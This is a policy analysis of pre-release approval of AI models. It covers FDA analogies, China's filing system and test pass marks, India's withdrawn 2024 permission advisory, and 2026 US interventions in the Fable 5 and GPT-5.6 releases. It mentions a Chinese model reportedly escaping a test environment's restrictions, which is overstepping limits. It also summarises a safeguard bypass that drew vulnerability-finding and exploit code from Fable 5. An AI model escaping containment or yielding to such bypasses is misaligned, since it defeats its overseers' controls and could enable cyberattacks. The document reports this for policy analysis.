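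The AI Now Institute (2024) is more doubtful, and warns that applying the FDA's approach to foundation models may be impossible. It thinks the approach works best for a finished application, because a reviewer can check whether it does a particular job safely. Experience supports this, as the FDA has already authorized more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, such as programs that look for signs of stroke in brain scans, each with a stated medical use.

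A company applies to sell a drug for a stated use, such as treating high blood pressure in adults, and its trials test that use. A general-purpose AI model has no such stated use. People use the same chatbot to write software, ask about their symptoms and plan crimes. A regulator could test whether it gives dangerous help with biological weapons, but a good result would not show that it was safe for anything else. Drugs have a milder version of this problem, since doctors can prescribe them for uses the FDA has not approved. But a doctor still has to decide whether to prescribe the drug to each patient, while nobody checks most requests to a chatbot.

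A model also changes more easily than a drug. A drug company needs permission to change the active ingredient of an approved drug, but a developer can retrain a model every few weeks or connect it to new tools. Anyone can alter a model whose weights are public, as researchers did with Llama 2 Chat. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to approve a plan for future changes to a medical device, so that the company does not have to apply again for each one. A similar plan could cover a developer's own updates, but it could not control what other people do with downloaded weights.

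The hardest difference to overcome between drugs and AI is in how well their effects can be measured. Researchers can count deaths in a drug trial or measure a tumor, and compare patients who got the drug with similar patients who did not. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* argues that AI regulators could adapt their demands to each use by following the FDA's flexibility about which outcomes count as proof. That is plausible for a program that reads medical scans. For a general-purpose model, nobody has established how well test scores predict harm after release. The worst harms, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, might also be too rare to appear in a trial of any size.

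### What an AI regulator could still borrow

The AI Now Institute considers the burden of proof one of the FDA's most useful features. The manufacturer must show that its product is safe, so the public does not have to discover any harm first. The same rule could apply to a product that changes or has many uses. But no developer can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every situation, so a law would have to list which dangers the developer must rule out and what evidence would be enough.

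If Stern's results apply to AI, publishing that list before anyone applies could also avoid much of the extra delay that the first applicant faces. A delay of 7.2 months is a modest part of a heart valve's commercial life, but a leading AI model may be out of date by then. The regulator would have to keep revising the list, though, because new models may have dangerous abilities that nobody thought to test for.

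Thalidomide shows the danger of controlling only the official release. The FDA kept the drug off the market while thousands of Americans took it as part of an experiment. An AI developer could give an unapproved model to thousands of selected customers and call it a test, or use it throughout its own business. An approval law would need to limit such access, as the 1962 amendments limited drug trials.

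Rogers's findings suggest reviewing models strictly at first and relaxing the rules as evidence accumulates. But he also found that moving a device type out of Class III increased patenting most when the type was young, so regulators would be strictest with AI when strictness discourages the most innovation. They could limit the damage by dropping a requirement once experience showed that it caught nothing, without waiting the decade that the FDA took to move contact lenses to a lighter class.

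The law should also leave injured people free to sue. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that FDA approval of a Class III device blocks many claims under state law. If an AI approval law had the same effect, developers could have much less incentive to look for dangers the regulator missed.

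## China's registration of AI services and India's withdrawn permission rule

China already has an approval system for AI. Companies must get most generative AI services onto an official list before the public can use them. By October 31, 2026, regulators had accepted 1,245 services, plus 955 applications that run on a model already on the list, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In March 2024, India's government told companies to seek its permission for some AI models, but it dropped the demand two weeks later.

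Chinese officials call their procedure "filing," but it works much like approval before release because companies usually wait months for acceptance.

### Who has to file

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on August 15, 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. An earlier draft would have made every provider apply for a security assessment before launch, but the final text requires one only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities," roughly those that could influence what many people think or do (Library of Congress, 2023).

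The narrower wording seems to have exempted few chatbots. Qian's *China's AI Landscape*, an analysis of more than 6,000 official records, says that developers must file all public-facing models before launch.

The Measures also require algorithm filing, a separate and older procedure. It comes from March 2022 rules on algorithms that recommend or rank content and January 2023 rules on synthetic text, voices and images, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide from the law firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026). An algorithm filing describes one function, such as generating speech, while a generative AI filing covers the model behind a service. A company with one model and several products may therefore have one generative AI filing and many algorithm filings.

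Suppose a bank wants to offer a chatbot to customers in China. If it trains a model, adapts someone else's or installs one on its own servers, it needs a full filing. If the chatbot instead sends questions to a model that has already completed filing, the bank only has to register the application. According to Sabio's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (2026), registration normally avoids a review of the underlying model's training data, but the bank still needs its own safety and privacy measures.

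In both cases, the bank applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The national CAC completes full filings, while the local office handles registrations. Once the chatbot is running, the bank must display the model's name and its filing or launch number.

### What escapes the system

*What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) says that internal research and tools used only by a company's own staff generally need no filing. Sabio writes for a firm that serves foreign companies entering China, but Qian likewise finds that the system excludes internal business use, military research and overseas operations. Companies that sell other businesses access to a model are not exempt, because the rules count a company that offers a model through a programming interface as a provider.

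Regulators therefore have no filing to examine while a developer uses a new model privately, so the system does not address Sastry and colleagues' worry about harm inside the company.

Updates leave a larger gap, because a company could get a modest chatbot accepted and later replace its model with a far more capable one without waiting for another decision. Qian reports that the records track families of models rather than versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share an entry. Few developers have refiled after an update.

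Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also fit the system poorly. The technical standard for filing defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programming interface, which does not obviously include someone who only publishes weights. A Chinese company that offers such a model to the public must file, but a user in Brazil does not have to.

### What the tests measure

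The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets out the current tests. This national standard took effect on November 1, 2025, and lists 31 risks:

- eight under "socialist core values," including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation
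- two kinds of inaccurate or useless answer, which matter most in fields such as medicine and finance

A provider prepares banks of test questions and updates them at least monthly. Regulators and outside testers can use the same methods. The main tests are these:

| What is tested | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content in answers | 1,000 questions checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90 percent of answers free of all 31 risks |
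| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5 percent |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of the data | At least 98 percent acceptable |

The test of unnecessary refusals includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroes, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse to discuss politics.

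The 90 percent pass mark works better for common, minor faults than for rare, serious ones. The main bank must contain at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 on each kind of political or discriminatory content. If a bank of 2,000 had only 50 questions on one risk, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A model that failed all 25 would lose 2.5 percentage points and could still pass.

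The standard's list of 31 risks does not specifically mention biological weapons or cyberattacks. Instructions for either might count as endangering national security or as content that other laws prohibit, but the standard does not require a separate test for them. Its tests are also based on a model's answers, so they would not measure what the model could do if someone removed its safety training.

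DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped draft the standard, along with universities and a police research institute. The companies brought technical knowledge, but they could also influence the tests for their own products. Georgetown's CSET, which published the English translation, says it is unclear how far regulators can enforce the stricter requirements when Chinese developers compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

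### Growth, waiting times and penalties

The number of accepted services has grown quickly. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the additions during that year, and subtracting the additions gives the 2024 totals. The totals for February and April 2026 are the end-of-2025 totals plus the increases reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and in a Digital Policy Alert entry for the following two months. Sabio gives the June totals, and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) gives those for August.

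| End of | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations more than doubled in the first ten months of 2026, which suggests that many businesses prefer to build on an accepted model. ABC Color cautions that the totals do not equal the number of models or companies. The totals also omit updates, so they understate how much new AI reaches the public.

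Qian estimates that approval usually takes two to five months for a developer's own model and two to three months for an application that uses an existing one, though times vary widely. A developer must finish the model before submitting it, so the review delays the launch. The wait is still shorter than the ten months the FDA aims to take to review an ordinary new drug, which has already gone through years of trials.

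The CAC's notices list services that completed the procedure but do not give the number of refused or abandoned applications, so nobody can calculate a refusal rate from them. A company might also withdraw or change its product after an official objects, and outsiders would see only a longer wait.

Penalties are more visible. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, regulators acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the July issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. These totals do not show how many of the products had skipped filing. In January the bulletin reported an appeal hearing in China's first case in which AI service providers were sentenced over obscene content. Providers therefore risk criminal punishment as well as losing access to the market.

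### The effect on Chinese innovation

Filing has not stopped Chinese laboratories from competing with American ones. In September, ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA ante avances locales* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 had come close to the most advanced American systems, despite American restrictions on chip sales. More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, were using generative AI by the end of June.

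China's registration system is good evidence that a country can require official acceptance and still have a strong AI industry. It does not show that filing is harmless, because nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done without it. American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, which could hide some of the harm done by China's regulation.

The system has only a mild effect on the leading laboratories, probably largely because an established developer waits once and can then improve its model without filing again. A new company has to wait before it can earn anything from the Chinese public, and it may have less money to cover its expenses until then.

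The system has also handled sudden demand. Filings for applications rose sharply about three months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and filings for newly developed models rose after about six months. Qian thinks companies were rushing to use R1 or compete with it. Private firms have filed most of the models since 2023, although state-owned companies and public bodies have become more active.

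Foreign companies may face a harder choice, since a model or hosting arrangement designed for another country may not meet the Chinese requirements. Apple's AI service for phones completed filing only in July 2026, along with those of Huawei, Samsung and four other brands. 天极网's *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* judged that Apple had fallen behind in China before it started, because its users had waited so long. It also mentions reports that Alibaba's Qwen would supply Apple's cloud model. Some of the delay may have come from finding a local partner rather than from the regulator.

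Comparisons of model performance don't measure the harm from political control. The July 2026 digital rights report from Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) describes political requirements as increasingly part of how Chinese AI systems are designed and operated. A model built under these rules can be excellent at programming but may still give a historian in Beijing evasive answers about China's past.

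### New concern about cyberattacks and loss of control

In 2026 Chinese officials paid more attention to what AI models can do. In May the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It requires developers to improve their ability to detect, stop and recover from improper behavior by agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) adds that officials have begun drafting a mandatory national safety standard for agents.

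In September a senior CAC official, Wang Lihong, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems. Researchers said that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute the month before.

The most concrete proposal is a draft that the commerce ministry published on October 16. It would add 40 technologies, many of them related to AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the draft would ban the export of AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. It could also restrict the overseas use of language models that officials consider "world-leading."

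Part of the scheme applied immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register with the government before exporting any of the 40 technologies. Registration covers selling or licensing the technology abroad, or passing control of it to a foreign owner. What counts as exporting a model is less clear. If publishing weights online counts, the rule could cover open-weight releases, which domestic filing largely does not.

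Some developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent removed cyber functions from its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model. The proposed export ban probably contributed but cannot be the only reason, because Z.AI had carried out security reviews before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would soon be able to do real harm in cybersecurity and then in biology.

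None of these measures adds a cyber or biological test to the filing procedure. A Chinese service can fail because of its answers about separatism, but no dedicated test checks whether it can break into a power company's network. The agent standard could eventually add such tests for some products, and in November the planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for developers.

### India's advisory of March 1, 2024

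India tried to require permission for some AI models without first building a system to handle requests. On March 1, 2024, shortly before national elections, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" models to Indian users.

The advisory also called for labels warning that a model could be wrong, a pop-up asking users to accept this, and hidden data for tracing AI-generated content. The advisory followed an answer by Google's Gemini chatbot to a journalist's question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi (Internet Governance Project, 2024). As in China, political speech was one of the Indian government's concerns.

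Startup founders objected immediately. IPRMENTLAW (2024), an Indian legal website, quotes Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, calling the advisory a "bad move by India." Small companies had no published test to prepare for and could not tell how long permission would take.

The advisory's legal force was also doubtful. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that such advisories are not binding under Indian law. The ministry presented this one as guidance on duties platforms already had under India's internet rules. Those duties are binding, so a cautious platform might still have followed the advisory to avoid a dispute over whether it had met them.

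On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement and, as Inc42 reports, a duty to send the government a compliance report. Companies still had to follow the remaining requirements immediately. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) presumes industry concerns prompted the change, while JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* points to ambiguities in the first text.

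Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, sees the reversal as a sign that Indian policy can adapt quickly. That is fair, since the ministry corrected itself within two weeks. But a consultation before March 1 would probably have revealed the same problems without alarming companies. India's AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 rely on existing laws and voluntary commitments rather than a new AI law or approval before release.

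### Why China could run a system that India could not

China's Interim Measures are a binding regulation, and the CAC can use them to keep a service off the market. India's ministry relied on an advisory, so a company that refused to ask for permission could have questioned whether the advisory was binding.

China also had the staff and procedures to decide on filings. In September and October 2026, the CAC and its local offices accepted 357 services and applications, or about six a day. They had handled algorithm filings before the 2023 Measures took effect. India's ministry announced its requirement before setting out what evidence it wanted, who would examine it or when an applicant would get an answer.

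Both governments began with a rule that was too broad. China narrowed its rule between the draft and the final text, and later published detailed tests. The phrase "public opinion attributes" is still vague, but developers can check their models against the pass marks in the standard. India's advisory did not define "unreliable." Every language model sometimes gives wrong answers, so the requirement could have applied to all of them.

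## The United States in 2026: model releases that waited for government consent

India's ministry told companies to ask for permission but dropped the demand within two weeks. The United States government also had no approval law for AI, but in June 2026 it forced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to withdraw a new model three days after launch. OpenAI then held back its next models for 13 days at the government's request. Critics call this de facto licensing, while the administration says its reviews are voluntary.

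### From Mythos to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic gave it only to selected partners so that companies running critical infrastructure could repair their own systems first. This gave them little extra time, because by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos (Axios, *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, 2026).

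President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI safety tests on his first day in office. Fifteen months later, his staff were considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before sale, and they briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. One option was a formal government review, but some officials preferred a system in which the government would see new models first but could not block them. On May 5, the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

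A signing planned for May 21 fell through, and Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), follows the milder option. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four parts:

1. Officials develop classified tests of models' ability to find and exploit security flaws. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models."
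2. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building will count.
3. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners."
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use the model early to improve their defenses.

The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait considerably longer.

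Trump stated in the order that nothing in its section on model releases may be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." But this disclaimer covers only that section, and a later clause preserves every power that agencies already had by law. The Commerce Department used one of these, its power over exports, ten days later.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identified other gaps: the order did not define a covered frontier model, it relied on existing budgets, and a voluntary review would miss models whose developers declined to take part. The report also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could attract hackers.

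### How a nationality rule removed Fable 5 for everyone

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards. American officials were therefore familiar with Fable, but no procedure set a deadline for their objections.

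An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in Bove's (2026) *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

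At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive covering two of its models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a ban on their use by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers the same day.

The ban on use by foreigners inside the country followed the usual rule on deemed exports. A chip designer can apply that rule because it employs a limited number of engineers and can check their citizenship. Anthropic served the public and had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time, and the directive took effect immediately. A billing address may show where someone lives, but it doesn't distinguish a Canadian programmer in Texas from her American colleagues.

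Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to companies, notes that many firms connect AI models to internal tools and automated systems. A foreign employee can send requests to the model through such a tool without logging in to Anthropic, so an American company could have caused a violation without knowing it. Anthropic had no time to build a system of checks and could comply only by switching the models off.

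Transformer argues, on fairly good evidence, that officials knew this would happen and used a nationality rule to block the model for Americans too. The official quoted by Axios said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. Both American and foreign criminals could exploit weak government systems, so that reason does not fit a rule aimed only at foreigners. But the first users to regain access were American organizations, so officials probably also cared about who was using the models.

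### Two accounts of the danger

The two sides broadly agree on how the dispute began. Researchers at Amazon found a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 would identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report and feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards too. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so someone who fully removed Fable 5's safeguards would have the more dangerous version.

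Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and the flaws minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, and named eight, including Anthropic's own much smaller Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also said that nobody had found a universal bypass, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything.

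Anthropic wanted Fable 5 to be available again, and it supplied most of the technical evidence in this dispute. But it named the models it compared, so others with access to the Amazon report could repeat the comparison. If the comparison is right, attackers could still do everything shown in that report after Fable 5 was withdrawn. A better version of the bypass could still have exposed abilities that the other eight models lacked, and Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a universal bypass.

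The government said less about its concern. Its letter to Anthropic gave no specific details, and officials offered only verbal evidence in the first hours. When the ban ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which does not explain what had been wrong with it. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If this account is accurate, the case for a short suspension while the experts checked the report is stronger than the case for an 18-day ban.

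### The terms on which Fable 5 returned

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Fable 5 became available worldwide on July 1, first on Anthropic's own platforms.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model, to catch the method Amazon had found. The classifier blocks that method more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. When this happens, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

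Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Its staff would work alongside government testers, and the company would reserve computing power for the testers and quickly report serious bypasses of the safeguards. These promises went beyond fixing the reported fault and resemble what a regulator might require of a licence holder. Anthropic might have made some of these promises anyway, because it was already testing models with the government before June.

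Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft has four measures: how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* cited a person familiar with the dispute as saying that such a scale might have prevented the export controls. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would have scored low on the first measure. The company and the government could still have disagreed about that score, but they would have been arguing about the same question.

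### GPT-5.6 and a request that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI avoided a ban by limiting its release from the start. On June 26, two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, it introduced three models under the name GPT-5.6. It said it had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities beforehand and, "at their request," was starting with a small group of trusted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the models to everyone that day.

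*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, also from DeepLearning.AI, puts the number of partners at around 20 and describes them as government-approved. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. If OpenAI had to wait for officials to accept each partner, the arrangement was a licensing system for customers rather than simple disclosure.

OpenAI's general release followed on July 9. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an Axios story from the day before, which reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light." The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release. That may be legally correct, since OpenAI needed no permit. But the company had limited its launch because officials asked, and it was working with them to reach a general release. It had also just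 seen what happened to a competitor that declined a similar request. A company in that position would reasonably treat the end of the government's objections as permission.

Altman later told CNBC that the process had been "very productive" and that both sides would learn from their first attempt. OpenAI expected to go through the process again, so he had good reason to speak well of it.

### The framework that only invited companies have read

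The executive order gave agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary framework for reviewing models. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said on August 3 that the agencies had met the deadline, but the official would not describe the framework. The next day White House staff explained it to a selected group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it.

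The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that outsiders could not settle, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

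Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the briefings and spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single office is in charge. During the 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. If those limits apply to the developer's own staff, they would also restrict private use of a new model for a month, which China's filing system does not do.

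Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to release. Developers may add or remove safeguards late in their work, so testing a nearly finished model is more realistic. It is also more expensive for the company, which could otherwise be preparing to sell the model.

The framework excludes open models and states that it does not restrict them after release. This is hard to justify on security grounds, because review before release should matter most for open models. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but a developer cannot recall published weights. The administration may have concluded that an American review could not stop Chinese developers from publishing similar models, so restricting American ones would only help their competitors. Nvidia's Jensen Huang advocates open models, and the company had staff at the August 4 meetings.

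Secrecy makes later releases difficult to judge. When an American company launches a closed model without mentioning a review, it may have completed one, declined one or learned that the model was not covered. Outsiders cannot tell which, so a count of delayed models would miss any delays that companies did not announce.

### The accord of September 29 and its first deadlines

On September 29 Trump signed an accord on AI safety with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. An AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, oversees it. The task force formally adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force and the companies agreed on several, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)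 lists:

- By December 31, 2026, each company forms an internal team and hires an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It also announces how it will introduce controls to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By January 31, 2027, each company has minimum standards for those controls. An independent committee of its board aims to meet by the same date to review whether the company is keeping to the accord.

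The controls will also cover biological security, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Gigantes de IA definem prazos para implementar acordo de segurança* (2026), and the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

The accord relies on audits rather than approval. An auditor who finds a fault cannot stop a release, and the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that the accord carries no penalty for missing a deadline. Semafor calls it nonbinding, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Microsoft, which agreed in May to let the Commerce Department test its models, has not signed.

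The accord is better than the August framework in one respect. The public knows which companies have signed it, what they have promised to do in the coming weeks and by when, so reporters can ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor. Reporters cannot check the framework in a similar way.

### The 2026 interventions as a licensing system

The three interventions in model releases left companies with little idea of the standard, the deadline or how to challenge a refusal.

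| | Fable 5 directive (June) | GPT-5.6 preview (June and July) | Framework (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Export control law | A request | Executive order, voluntary |
| Standard | No specific concern in the letter | No published standard | Classified tests and undefined terms |
| Time limit | None announced | None announced | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
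| Challenge | Mainly within the Commerce Department | No formal decision to challenge | The order creates no right to sue |
| Models covered | Two versions of one Anthropic model | Three OpenAI models | The most advanced closed models |

Only the Fable 5 directive relied on a power to compel. Greenberg Traurig describes it as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model for national security reasons. The Commerce Department's theory is debatable, because its older guidance treated renting computing power as a service rather than an export, and chatbot users receive answers, not the model's weights. Officials could reply that the answers convey controlled know-how, or that letting a foreigner operate dangerous software amounts to exporting it. Anthropic described the directive as legal and complied, so the dispute did not test these arguments.

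The lack of a standard does more damage than the lack of a statute. Chinese developers can aim for published pass marks, while American developers cannot run the NSA's classified tests, although the order allows officials to share assessments with them where appropriate. Some secrecy is reasonable, because detailed cyber tests could help attackers and developers could train a model to pass questions they had seen. Those risks do not justify secrecy about the definition of a covered model, the agency in charge or the steps in a review. The FDA publishes its procedures while keeping companies' trade secrets confidential.

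The delays so far have been short. GPT-5.6 waited 13 days, while Chinese filing and FDA review both take months. But a drug company knows the target date when it applies, whereas OpenAI could promise its customers only "the coming weeks." The executive order's 30-day limit improves on this, but the order has no rule for what happens if officials ask for more time on day 29. A company could legally go ahead, though after June few would be confident that Commerce would let them.

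Anthropic had little formal recourse, because most export control decisions are exempt from ordinary court review and the executive order creates no right to sue the government. The company published its objections and negotiated. It was already fighting the administration in federal court over the Pentagon's decision in early 2026 to label it a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

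Other people have considered suing. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who expected the courts to decide the matter eventually and asked who outside the AI companies would have standing to bring a free-speech case. The directive was addressed to Anthropic rather than to its customers, and a customer who could switch to another model might struggle to show a serious injury. A foreign employee whom the directive barred from using her own company's product would have a clearer complaint.

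The policy was weakest on equal treatment. The government barred Fable 5 over a demonstration that eight other models could match, according to Anthropic's tests, yet those models stayed on sale. The difference in how it treated Anthropic and OpenAI is easier to explain, since OpenAI agreed to wait and Anthropic did not. But this means a company's treatment depended partly on its willingness to cooperate, as well as on any danger its product posed. The Pentagon dispute makes officials' motives even harder to judge. Transformer found it impossible to tell whether they were worried about safety or trying to crush a company they disliked.

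### What the interventions cost customers

Fable 5 customers lost the model for about 19 days. Mythos 5 partners lost theirs for at least 14 days, which interrupted their use of it to find and repair flaws in their defenses. Anthropic's other models remained available, so both groups lost only the new model's advantage over the next best one. A ban on Fable 5 would have been far more disruptive after six months, but the model had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses are likely to have come to depend on it.

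Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool that could call either model, switch those tools to another model, and check whether the replacement met their contracts and industry rules. Companies that let their software adopt the newest model automatically were the most exposed, since they might not have known they were using Fable 5. A bank or hospital that must validate each model before use could have spent far more on switching than it would have lost by waiting.

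The stricter classifier continued to cause problems for users after July 1. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes complaints about restricted programming tasks and blocked questions in basic biology. Some users also objected to their subscriptions' limits on Fable 5 use, but Anthropic set those limits as a business decision.

OpenAI described Terra, one of the three GPT-5.6 models, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. By a rough calculation, a company that spent $10,000 a day on GPT-5.5 and would have moved all that work to Terra on June 26 paid about $65,000 more over the 13 days. This is an upper limit for a company of that size, because few customers could have switched on the first day. Customers waiting for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three, got worse results from the older model, and that loss is much harder to price.

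Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its May funding round, and the company had filed to sell shares to the public. Bove points out that an ongoing risk of the government turning off Anthropic's models could have interfered with the share sale. That risk gave the company a strong reason to reach an agreement quickly, whatever it thought of the evidence.

### The defense

The best argument for the interventions is that the danger was real and no better tool was available. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Hospitals and small banks cannot repair their systems quickly. Holding back a model for a few weeks lets defenders use it first, which is why Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April without being ordered to.

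The directive's speed also supports the government's case. It took effect in an evening, while the Commerce Department's last major rule on chips took years of revision, and Congress had passed no law that let an agency review a model before release. The directive was also reversible, so if officials were wrong, customers lost less than three weeks. Waiting for proof of a serious bypass, on the other hand, might have allowed permanent damage to a power company or a hospital.

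Some critics of the administration accept part of this. Asad Ramzanali, a former Biden technology official, told Axios that, given where things stood, the effort to set rules was right for both the companies and the government, "but we should never have been here." The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and another administration might have done the same. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

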